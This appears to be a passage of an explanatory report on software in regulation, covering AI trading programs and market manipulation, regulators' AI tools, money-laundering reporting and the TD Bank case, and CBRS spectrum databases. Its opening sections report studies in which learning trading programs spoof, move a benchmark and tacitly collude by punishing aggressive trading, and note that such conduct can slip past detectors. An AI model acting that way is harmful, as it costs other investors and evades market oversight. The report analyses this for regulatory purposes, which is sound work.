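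This is a problem for US law, which defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. *What criminal and civil law tell us about safe RL* (Ashton, 2021) gives one reason for focusing on intent. Most attempts at manipulation fail, so a law that required a successful change in price would let most manipulators go. Intent also separates two people who place the same order. A manipulator expects the purchase itself to push the price up, while an honest buyer expects it to rise for some other reason. Training a program on profit alone does not teach it to treat the two cases differently.

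*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied a related form of manipulation in a simulated market. A benchmark is a published figure, such as an average price, that determines what other contracts pay. The manipulator traded in the market and also held contracts tied to the benchmark. It lost out on its trades but more than made up for this on the contracts by moving the benchmark. The other traders, who followed simple rules, were worse off, as was anyone on the opposite side of the contracts. A detector that looked for unusually profitable trades would therefore miss this manipulator. It would also need data on the contracts, which may be in another market under another regulator.

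One way regulators can deal with the problem of intent is to ask what the firm knew. If the firm's tests showed the program spoofing and the firm kept running it, a court could reasonably hold the firm responsible. But this gives firms an incentive not to examine their programs closely.

Rules can also define manipulation by its effect. European and UK market abuse rules cover orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose civil penalties without proving that the trader meant to mislead. But a market maker who makes five offers to sell the same 1,000 shares could mislead people too, so the rules must allow orders placed for legitimate reasons, and someone has to judge which reasons are legitimate.

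The simplest approach is to punish firms for poor controls. Rathi gives the example of a Citigroup company that the FCA fined £27.7 million after its systems let a trader sell $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The FCA did not need to show bad intent. To apply this approach to learning programs, regulators have to define adequate controls. Rathi told the same audience that people cannot approve every decision at market speed and may not even understand why a program chose a particular trade. He suggested that firms set limits beforehand, watch for unexpected behaviour while the program runs, and guard against later changes in how it performs. He did not think one answer would suit every use.

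### Profits without an agreement

Learning programs can harm a market even if none of them manipulates the price. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether such programs could learn to act like a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit competition.

In the simulated market, a few speculators know better than everyone else what an asset is worth. Other traders place orders at random, which partly hides the speculators' trades. When the speculators buy heavily, the price rises towards the true value and their advantage shrinks. They would make more money as a group if each traded cautiously, but each could gain by trading a little more than the others. In ordinary competition, they trade more for this reason, which keeps their profits down.

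Dou and colleagues first worked out mathematically when collusion was possible. They then replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program estimates how much each action will earn in each situation, updates its estimates after every round, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they settled on cautious trading and made more than they would have under competition. Prices also reflected the speculators' information less well.

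One way the trading programs colluded was by punishing aggressive trading. When there was little random trading, an unusual price meant that someone had probably traded too aggressively. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves, which cut everyone's profits and discouraged any program from doing so first. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and human cartels use similar threats.

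The other way the programs came to trade cautiously required no threats. When there was a lot of random trading, an aggressive order sometimes lost a large amount through bad luck. The program then lowered its estimate of the profit from aggressive trading and stopped trying it, so it never learned that the strategy was profitable on average. Cautious orders lost less when luck was bad, so the programs kept using them. All the programs made this mistake and benefited from it.

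Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion. Brown argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection has legal force because US competition law generally requires an agreement before it treats cooperation on prices as illegal. But it doesn't answer the economic concern, which is that other investors lose as much when programs end up trading cautiously without a plan as when people plan it.

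It is less clear whether this would happen in a real market. Yang (2025), in discussion slides on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, stresses that the paper studies the programs' behaviour once learning has stabilised, in a game that repeats forever. Real markets may change before the programs reach that point. Real trading firms also use different methods, and a new firm can enter and trade aggressively against the cautious ones. Accidental cooperation looks especially fragile, since any firm that discovered its program had abandoned a profitable strategy would want to fix it. Cooperation through threats could be more durable, because a firm that stopped cooperating would provoke retaliation from the others.

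The simulations therefore show that this behaviour doesn't require communication, but not how common it is. Surveillance data would not easily show that either. A spoofing detector can look for a suspicious sequence of orders, whereas these programs simply trade less than they would under competition. To notice the difference, a regulator would have to estimate the competitive level of trading. It could run firms' programs against one another in a test market, although the results would again depend on how realistic the test was.

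### New tools in 2026

Several market regulators said in 2026 that they were adopting more AI. The CFTC has an obvious reason to do so, because its full-time staff has fallen to 543 from 708 at the end of its 2024 financial year, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association. CFTC chairman Michael Selig told Congress in April that AI and surveillance tools were critical for policing the markets, and that the agency was running efficiently. The CFTC's 2027 budget request included 650 full-time positions and an extra $11 million for its data division, FedScoop reports. By October, Selig was saying that the agency was building its own AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

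The CFTC is also considering how its rules apply to the programs it will be watching. At a forum on 28 October, Selig asked who is accountable when software trades cryptocurrency on a user's behalf, using the example of a refrigerator that earns money from its own holdings (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). Selig has indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice.

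The executive director of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, discussed its ambitions for AI and the obstacles to them at a conference in November, according to Paperjam's *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communications. The article's coverage includes ESMA and the National Futures Association, the self-regulatory organisation for the US derivatives industry. Exposures are the amounts firms stand to lose if prices move or a trading partner fails. Monitoring them can warn a regulator of danger even if nobody has done anything wrong. Monitoring messages can supply the evidence of intent that orders lack.

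In 2024 the FCA brought firms and technologists together to explore how machine learning could detect manipulation that spans several trading venues, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. Rathi (2026) said in a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that in October the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" and to intervene more quickly when it found problems.

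Rathi's draft speech for a City of London dinner on 22 October described how agents could review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and point out gaps or worrying details to staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). This would automate some of the work analysts do after an alert, where surveillance backlogs tend to form. The draft gave no timetable and left judgments about possible AI-driven manipulation to human specialists.

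## Money-laundering reports: bank software feeding government software

US regulators can search a record of almost every stock order, but they have no similar record of bank payments. Banks must monitor their own customers and report suspicious activity to the government. Software flags payments for bank staff to examine, and investigators use other software to search the reports. Banks may report so much that investigators can't tell which reports matter, or monitor so little that they miss serious crimes, as TD Bank did for years.

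### Following one payment

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Criminals can avoid being reported by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a customer's behaviour looks suspicious. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

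Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days, then sends $38,000 to a company abroad. None of the deposits is large enough to require a cash report. But the bank's software also applies a set of rules, which banks call scenarios, to recent transactions. One scenario detects repeated deposits just under $10,000 followed by a large transfer. The owner's transactions match, so the software produces an alert. The money has probably gone by then, because banks usually do this kind of monitoring after making the payment.

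An analyst looks for an innocent explanation. Perhaps the café had a stall at a festival and the owner spent the takings on an Italian coffee machine. If an invoice confirms this, the analyst closes the alert. If the recipient seems to be a shell company with no connection to coffee, the analyst passes the case to an investigator, who decides whether to file a SAR.

The investigator does not need proof of a crime to file a report. Under the rules described in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), issued against TD Bank, a bank must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It must also report them if they have no apparent lawful purpose and it can find no reasonable explanation. The bank generally has 30 days to report after it first detects the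 relevant facts, and it may not tell the café owner about the report.

The report then enters FinCEN's database, where a detective investigating the foreign company might search for its name and find the café. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 agencies can use its search tool, which lets users filter results and upload lists of names. They ran 2.5 million searches that year. Federal agencies whose own systems connect to the data ran another 61 million, presumably many of them automated.

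Police can also ask FinCEN to send banks a list of suspects, which the banks check against their customers. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests in the 2025 fiscal year, covering 6,883 suspects, and financial firms reported 64,259 matches.

### What happens to the reports

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.8 million of them, according to the web version of FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. Firms also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

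The review gives no total for the reports that investigators actually used. It does give figures for cases with a connection to a report:

| Measure, fiscal year 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| New criminal tax investigations whose main suspect appeared in at least one report | 88.6% |
| New criminal tax investigations that began with a report | 11.7% |
| Active FBI investigations of complex financial crime with a link to a SAR or cash report | 38.8% |
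| Active FBI investigations of international terrorism with a link to a SAR or cash report | 15.1% |

Figures from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) suggest that reports add to existing cases far more often than they start new ones. Even the 88.6% figure may exaggerate the reports' value. A cash report may show only that a suspect runs a cash-heavy business, and a bank may file a SAR because it has heard about an investigation. TD Bank, for instance, began reporting transactions linked to one large Ponzi scheme only after law enforcement asked about it.

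Few SARs seem to concern people the FBI is investigating. The five FBI programmes in the review list about 20,000 SARs that named their suspects, or 0.4% of the year's total. Other agencies also use SARs, and a report may become useful years later, so the share of useful reports must be higher. Even a share ten times as high would be only about 4%. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of users who searched the data found it valuable, although FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

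### Why higher fines can produce worse information

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model of a bank and a government to explain why banks might report too many transactions. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is money laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees whether the bank filed a report but not how suspicious the bank was, and chooses how thoroughly to investigate.

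If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never does so for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts mentions one such mistake, a false report about Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

In an example with invented numbers, a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering. Its monitoring is right 90% of the time, so 180 transactions look suspicious, and half of those are laundering. The other 820 look ordinary, but 10 of them are laundering. Each report costs the bank $50. The government investigates 90 of the transactions the bank reports. It also investigates 10 that the bank doesn't report, because otherwise the bank would risk nothing by not reporting.

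The bank reports a transaction when

q × i × F > c

where q is the chance that the transaction is laundering, i is the chance that the government investigates it without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of reporting.

With a fine of $20,000, failing to report a suspicious transaction costs the bank an average of $122 (½ × 10/820 × $20,000), so it pays the $50 to report. Failing to report an ordinary-looking one costs an average of about $3 (10/820 × 10/820 × $20,000), so the bank does not report it. If the government raises the fine to $500,000, the $3 becomes $74, which is more than the $50 cost of reporting, so the bank reports every transaction.

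| | Fine of $20,000 | Fine of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Transactions investigated | 100 | 100 |
| Laundering cases found | about 45 | about 10 |

The bank knows as much as before, but the government can no longer tell which transactions the bank found suspicious. The government finds about 10 cases, the same as if it had received no reports and chosen 100 transactions at random. If monitoring costs $10 a transaction, the bank monitors and reports selectively only when the fine is between about $17,300 and $336,200. Below that range, the bank saves money by not monitoring. Takáts calls this rise and fall in successful prosecutions as fines increase an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue.

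The model implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more, which already increases the bank's risk of paying a fine. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the money to the industry in some other way.

Automation can cause the same problem without any change in the fine. If software cuts the cost of a report from $50 to $1, the bank will report an ordinary transaction to avoid the $3 risk of staying silent. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology could have this effect. Better monitoring software reduces reporting, because a bank that is more confident a transaction is innocent has less reason to report it. The result depends on whether banks automate the paperwork faster than they improve detection.

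### Does it happen?

Takáts found a pattern in US data that fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after the September 2001 attacks. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks filed reports to protect themselves, whether or not the transactions were suspicious.

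This evidence is suggestive at best. It covers only a few years, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so a SAR that led to a drug or fraud conviction might not appear in the count.

Evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. A rise in reports therefore isn't enough to prove that banks are crying wolf. This is consistent with Takáts, whose model also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting.

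The model also leaves out search tools. Real SARs contain names, account numbers and a written explanation, so a detective who already has a suspect's name can find the right report among millions. Extra reports may even help that detective. They are more of a problem for an analyst looking for new suspects, who has to decide which reports to read first. This could help explain why many tax investigations are connected to a report but few begin with one.

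### TD Bank: software that did not look

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank had deliberately left most cheques, all domestic electronic transfers between banks and many other transactions out of its automated monitoring. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

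The department's announcement, also available from the IRS as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), attributes this to cost-cutting. Executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets could not grow from year to year. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, even as it introduced new services such as Zelle, which lets people send money to each other by phone.

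Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. One brought in large amounts of cash and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing it. Another deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia, using cards that five employees helped supply. Better software alone would not have stopped these schemes, because some of the staff who should have raised concerns were helping the launderers.

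TD's staff could not keep up even with the alerts that the software did produce. According to FinCEN's order, there were backlogs from 2016 to 2019, and the compliance team was smaller in 2022 than in 2020 although alerts were still rising. Managers listed keeping costs flat as an "accomplishment" in their annual self-assessments. TD neither admitted nor denied the findings that went beyond its guilty pleas.

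TD Bank agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case. FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty and found that TD had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. For years, TD seems to have made a calculation similar to the one in Takáts's model, in which a bank stops monitoring when the fines it expects are smaller than the cost of monitoring.

TD had failed differently in an earlier case, over which FinCEN fined it in 2013. The case involved a Ponzi scheme run by Scott Rothstein, a Florida lawyer. TD's software had raised repeated alerts about Rothstein's accounts over 18 months, but staff had not done enough about them. A supervisor could discover that failure by checking how staff handled a sample of alerts. That check would miss payments that never reached the software, so the supervisor also needs to ask what share of all transactions the software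 covers. TD's regulators and internal auditors noticed problems with its monitoring, but the bank kept postponing the repairs.

Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank, had similar trouble. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against it, including the largest fine ever imposed by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the OCC found the bank's system had failed to monitor trillions of dollars in transactions properly, which made many SARs late. The bank had known for years that it was not passing some suspicious activity to its investigators. It admitted the violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026).

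### Looser rules on reporting

While punishing these banks, the government has also tried to reduce unnecessary reporting. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators told banks that a transaction close to $10,000 is not by itself a reason to file a SAR. They also said banks don't have to conduct a separate review of each reported customer to see whether the activity continues, or document every decision not to file. Requiring that documentation may encourage crying wolf, because a bank may find it easier to file a report than to justify not filing one. The 2025 filing figures end in September, so they can't show whether the guidance worked.

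Earlier that year FinCEN had stopped requiring US companies to tell it who owned them. This saved companies paperwork but removed information that could have helped investigators identify the owners of shell companies. According to the law firm Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings. By April 2026 FinCEN had also proposed a rule to fully implement its whistleblower programme, which rewards people who report violations. Whistleblowers could be especially useful in cases like TD's, because employees may know what their bank's software does not check.

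### Supervisors trail the firms they oversee

To judge a bank's monitoring, supervisors need to understand its software, and many have little experience with AI themselves. The most widely quoted figures come from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. It asked financial firms and regulators how far they had got in adopting AI:

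| Stage of AI adoption | Firms (352) | Regulators (130) |
|---|---|---|
| Very limited or none | 3% | 8% |
| Exploring | 16% | 40% |
| Piloting | 41% | 33% |
| Scaling | 26% | 18% |
| Transforming | 14% | 2% |

40% of firms and about 20% of regulators are in the last two stages. Only two regulators (2%) are at the most advanced stage.

The sample limits what these figures can show. Participation was voluntary, and respondents rated their own organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the 130 regulators, 79 were in emerging or developing economies and only two were in North America, so the survey provides little evidence about American agencies. More than half of the firms were fintechs, which tend to adopt technology early. In advanced economies alone, 33% of regulators and 51% of firms had reached the last two stages, a smaller relative gap than in the full sample.

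A second survey found a wider gap in the use of generative AI. In an S&P Global report, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues describe a study of 148 supervisors in which 2% had deployed generative AI on a sustained basis, while 30% of financial firms claimed to have deployed it fully. They attribute the gap partly to poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff. Supervisors must also be able to explain and legally defend their decisions, which limits the models they can use.

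A supervisor does not need to use as much AI as a bank, since it does not do many of the tasks that firms use AI for, such as customer support. More worryingly, 54% of the supervisors in that study said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools. Only 24% of authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on firms' use of AI, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

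In the Cambridge survey, 28% of regulators were at least piloting AI agents, compared with 52% of firms. Fernández and colleagues found that supervisors mostly use them as assistants for low-risk internal work. One central bank they interviewed has an agent that identifies the main risks at a supervised firm and suggests next steps to a human analyst. The agent cut review time from a week to less than a day and could flag problems that people might miss.

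Supervising money-laundering controls is one of regulators' more common uses of AI. In the Cambridge survey, 8 of the 78 regulators for which it was relevant had fully deployed AI for this purpose and another 13 were testing it. The UK's FCA, which already plans to use AI in its supervision, may soon need such tools. According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, it is preparing to take over the supervision of money-laundering controls at about 60,000 more businesses, including law and accountancy firms, from roughly two dozen professional bodies. Only 29% of the law firms and 24% of the accountancy firms assessed in 2024–25 fully complied with the rules.

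## Radio spectrum: databases that decide who may transmit

In part of the US radio spectrum, software grants permission to transmit in advance, whereas the software that monitors trades and bank payments mostly looks for misconduct after it has happened. Transmitters in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), a band around 3.5 GHz, may operate only while a privately run database allows it, and those near the coast must clear a frequency within minutes if the Navy needs it for radar. Nobody has publicly reported harm to the radars. But the databases do not settle conflicts among users who have free access to the band, and they cannot catch a device that transmits without permission.

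### Why case-by-case licensing could not cope

Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other. Regulators have traditionally prevented this by studying each proposed transmitter, or by selling one company exclusive use of a frequency over a wide area and leaving that company to coordinate its own transmitters. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) manages private users and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) manages federal agencies. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, cites an NTIA official's figure of 92,000 frequency assignments to federal agencies in 2024.

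CBRS requires far more decisions than that. The Wireless Innovation Forum (2025), an industry body that develops standards for the band, counted 423,016 transmitters with about 1.26 million grants of spectrum on 30 September 2025. Many belong to factories, farms or small internet providers, which may move them or switch them off. Whether an application should be approved can also change whenever a ship turns on its radar nearby, and no team of engineers could redo the calculations in time.

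The FCC's *Shared Commercial Operations in the 3550–3650 MHz Band* (2015) set up a system for sharing the band, designed mainly for small transmitters. The Navy was already using the band for radar. Selling the whole band to a few phone companies would have required fewer decisions, but the FCC would have had to move the radars or keep commercial transmitters away from the coasts, where many Americans live.

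### Three tiers of users

The rules rank users in three tiers. Those at the top are incumbents, existing users that newcomers must not disturb.

| Tier | Who uses it | How they get access | Whose interference they are protected from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Mainly Navy radars and some satellite ground stations | They were there first | Both lower tiers |
| Priority access | Companies with a county-wide licence for a 10 MHz channel | Auction | Free users and other priority licensees |
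| General access | Almost anyone with approved equipment | No licence fee | Nobody |

The current federal regulations, published online in the eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service*, allow up to seven priority licences in a county, and one company can hold up to four of them. The 2020 auction attracted 228 bidders and raised $4.6 billion, according to *CBRS in 2026*, the Technology Policy Institute's summary of a panel discussion. Free users can transmit on a licensed channel wherever the licensee has no active equipment to protect.

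### Finding radars without asking the Navy

The databases could easily protect a ship's radar if the Navy reported the ship's location, but that would reveal the movements of warships. Private companies therefore operate sensors along the coast that detect radar signals and notify the databases, which the FCC calls Spectrum Access Systems. The rules restrict connections between these systems and military databases, and forbid the systems to keep unnecessary information about ships' positions.

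If a sensor fails, its operator must assume that a radar is present and activate protection for that stretch of coast. This protects the Navy's radar but can disrupt other users of the spectrum. In February 2024, storms in California cut the power to one of Google's sensor sites and damaged another. Automatic protection would have affected hundreds of transmitters, some of them carrying information about the storms to people in their path.

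The FCC suspended the requirement for up to two weeks, on condition that Google restore protection immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Department of Defense asked. The FCC's *Google LLC Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver of Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2024) lists similar waivers after five earlier storms. Officials had to make the decision because the software could not weigh protection for an absent radar against the needs of a cut-off town.

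### From registration to shutdown

Suppose a farm wants to install a base station to connect its machinery. The device first registers with an access system. It must report its location to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically, along with its antenna height, serial number and the owner's contact details. If it is a more powerful model, a professional must install it and report which way the antenna points. The access system checks that the FCC has certified the model.

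The device then requests a channel and a power level. The access system calculates how strong the device's signal would be when it reaches nearby incumbents and priority users, taking other transmitters into account. If the result is within the limits, the system issues a grant. Otherwise the farm may have to accept another channel or less power.

Even with a grant, the device must keep checking in with the access system, in an exchange engineers call a heartbeat. Each reply extends its permission to transmit for a limited time. If the farm's internet connection fails, the permission runs out and the device must stop transmitting. An access system can therefore clear a channel even when it can't reach every transmitter.

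When a radar appears, these time limits apply:

| Who must act | What they must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access system | Confirm that affected transmitters have stopped or moved to a free frequency | 300 seconds after the sensor's notice |
| Base station | Obey an instruction to stop, change frequency or change power | 60 seconds |
| Phone or other user device | Obey its base station | 10 seconds |

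Permission to transmit originally lasted four minutes. A base station has another 60 seconds to stop transmitting, which brings the total to 300 seconds, the access system's limit. But with such short permissions, a brief internet fault could silence even a transmitter in Kansas, hundreds of miles from the nearest warship.

In 2024 regulators relaxed the check-in requirement for devices outside the areas affected by radar activity. According to the Wireless Innovation Forum (2024), these devices now need to check in only every 24 hours. Google Cloud's *What's new in Spectrum Access System* reports that, in practice, access systems have extended permission to six hours. The network equipment maker Ericsson explains that a longer period could have disrupted the regular exchange of data between access systems.

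### Adding up weak signals

A transmitter that is harmless on its own can cause harm in company, because a radar receives the combined power of all the signals that reach it. Engineers measure such signals in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which 0 dBm is one milliwatt and each step of 10 multiplies the power by ten. If N signals arrive with the same strength P, their total is

total = P + 10 log₁₀ N

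Suppose that 20 transmitters each reach a radar at −155 dBm and that the limit for their total is −144 dBm. (These numbers are invented.) Each signal is less than a tenth of the limit. But 10 log₁₀ 20 is about 13, so together they reach −142 dBm, which is too strong. The largest number that can stay on is

N = 10^((−144 + 155) ÷ 10) ≈ 12.6

so 12 can continue and the other 8 must stop or change frequency. With 12 the total is −144.2 dBm, and a thirteenth would raise it to −143.9.

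Real signals differ in strength, so it matters which transmitters stop. If one of the 20 signals arrived at −145 dBm, it would contribute as much as ten of the others. An access system could keep only two others on alongside that transmitter, but 12 others if it switched that transmitter off. Souryal and Nguyen (2019) modelled the standard algorithm for choosing which transmissions to suspend in *Effect of Federal Incumbent Activity on CBRS Commercial Service*. They found that lowering a base station's antenna could sometimes be worthwhile, because the station lost less area in normal coverage than it saved from interruption by radar.

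Access systems also need one another's data. Suppose two of them each managed 10 of the original 20 transmitters. Each would calculate a total of −145 dBm from its own transmitters, which is within the limit, but the radar would receive −142 dBm from all 20. The rules therefore require competing access systems to share the information they need to coordinate.

The rules use the same calculation to protect other users. For a satellite ground station in the band, they cap the combined signal from all transmitters on its channel within 150 km at −129 dBm per MHz. A priority user is entitled to a limit of −80 dBm across its 10 MHz channel. The ground station's limit is much stricter because it receives very faint transmissions from space.

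These calculations depend on assumptions about how far signals travel. Until 2024, one assumption was that every transmitter always operated at maximum power. The revised method uses more typical activity levels and allows for buildings and trees that block signals from low antennas. According to the Wireless Innovation Forum, the area in which radar can interrupt commercial users shrank by as much as 98%. NTIA estimated that the changes would open service to about 72 million more people. No one had to replace a transmitter, but the smaller margin for error makes it more important that the new assumptions are accurate.

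### The record so far

More than 437,000 CBRS transmitters are in operation, according to *Industry Stats*, a page by the cable industry's trade association, NCTA. The figure comes from the OnGo Alliance, which promotes the band. Government data in *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (Boulware and Romaniello, 2024) show 400,403 in July 2024, about three times as many as in April 2021. The analysis found that two thirds were in rural areas and that almost 95% used at least some free spectrum.

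NTIA said in 2024 that nobody had reported any harmful interference to federal operations. A speaker from NCTA said the same at a Technology Policy Institute panel in February 2026. NTIA's statement is stronger evidence, because NTIA represents the federal agencies that would suffer from interference, while NCTA represents cable companies, which use the band and want to keep it as it is.

An absence of reports is still weaker evidence than a measurement, because a radar crew might not recognise a slight loss of range as interference, and the Navy might not publicise a problem if it found one. The lack of reports since commercial service began in 2020 does make frequent, serious disruption unlikely, since the Navy would have had strong reason to complain about it. It also reflects some caution in the system's design, which until 2024 interrupted many transmitters that probably posed no threat.

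### Free users have no referee

Free users can interfere with one another, and the rules give them no protection. *Saving Private Cellular* (Tariq and Mittal, 2026) explains that an access system must approve a free user's request if the higher tiers are protected from interference, even when a neighbouring free user is already on the same channel. The rules require operators of the more powerful transmitters to cooperate but do not specify how to divide the channels. A measurement study cited in the paper found that neighbouring networks can cut each other's data speeds by up to 25%.

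Tariq and Mittal simulated two base stations 1.5 km apart with 15 users between them. They first gave each station half the spectrum, then let both use all of it without coordination. Users well away from the other station gained 59% in speed at one station and 100% at the other, which shows that the even split had wasted spectrum. Users in the area where the signals overlapped lost 45% and 68% of their speed.

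An ideal coordinator would reserve spectrum for users where the two stations' coverage overlaps and let both stations share the rest. In the simulation, this gave every group of users speeds 11% to 88% higher than the equal split did. But the coordinator would need to know which users were suffering interference, and a company could exaggerate the number to get more exclusive spectrum.

Somebody would also have to decide what a fair share is. Dividing spectrum by number of users would reward companies for reporting fake users, while equal shares for each company would give a farm with one base station as much as a cable company with dozens. Tariq and Mittal prefer equal shares for each base station, since fake base stations are harder to create than fake users. The industry has drawn up a similar voluntary scheme, but it works only if every operator in an area joins.

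The FCC gave access systems precise limits for protecting the Navy and priority licensees but no rule for choosing between two free users with equal rights, so better software alone would not solve this problem.

### The dispute over higher power

The largest phone companies want to use much stronger signals in the band. The most powerful base stations are currently limited to 50 watts per 10 MHz. In 2019 AT&T proposed a limit about 32 times as high, and in 2021 Dish suggested a further category at about 320 times the current limit. Verizon, which spent nearly $2 billion on priority licences, has also proposed a high-power category. The FCC asked for comments on the issue in 2024 but has not decided.

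The main argument for higher power is that it would improve coverage. Neighbouring bands already allow it, as Urgent Communications' *Will the FCC raise CBRS power levels?* points out, and phone companies use those bands for 5G over wide areas. On the Technology Policy Institute's panel, Tom Power, a former lawyer for the wireless industry's trade association, argued that stronger signals from fewer towers could have served rural areas more cheaply. The companies also say the band is underused. In the auctions, bidders paid 22 cents per MHz for each person covered, compared with 73 to 74 cents in a neighbouring band. Another panellist attributed the gap more to uncertainty about the rules than to sharing.

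Opponents reply that a stronger signal for one user leaves less room for others. The most detailed study on their side is Spectrum for the Future's *Negative Impacts of Higher Power Operation on the Citizens Broadband Radio Service*. The group, whose members include cable companies, small internet providers and consumer organisations, commissioned it from the consultancy Valo Analytica. The consultants built a copy of an access system and ran it on registration data from more than 430,000 transmitters. At 32 times the current power limit, the protected area around priority users would nearly double on average, and at 320 times it would roughly triple. Free users on the same channel would have to leave those areas.

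The study also simulated the effect on individual networks. Miami International Airport, which uses CBRS for security and baggage handling, would lose almost a third of its capacity if a single high-power transmitter operated almost anywhere in the Miami area. Amplex, an Ohio internet provider, already suffers outages from powerful Canadian transmitters 80 to 200 km away. No US access system controls those transmitters, so the comparison is imperfect, but the outages show how far such signals can reach.

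In Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026), Valo's founder, Andy Clegg, who helped design CBRS while at Google, also warned that a strong signal can disrupt receivers on the next channel as well as its own. Access systems have no rules for preventing this, so to allow higher power the FCC would have to change more than one number in the software.

Other groups that oppose higher power have also paid for research. The American-Made 5G Coalition commissioned a study that counted about 1,500 private networks at factories and other sites, three quarters of them using CBRS. According to Neenan (2026), in *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*, a June report for the OnGo Alliance, Spectrum for the Future and three other groups reached similar figures and put the number of transmitters at more than 442,000. The calculations in all three studies may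 be sound, but their sponsors all oppose higher power and had no reason to ask how many more people a high-power network would reach.

Arpan Sura, an adviser to the FCC's chairman, has questioned whether the number of devices is a good measure of use. A transmitter may be registered and carry almost no traffic. The companies that run the access systems have better data on coverage but have not published it. The FCC can require them to hand it over, since its rules entitle it to any information an access system stores.

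Sura also said that the FCC had more urgent priorities. In March 2026, Senators Lujan and Fischer (2026) asked it to keep the current power levels. In October, CBRS supporters still feared higher power levels or an auction of the band, Neenan (2026) reported in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*.

### Depending on private operators

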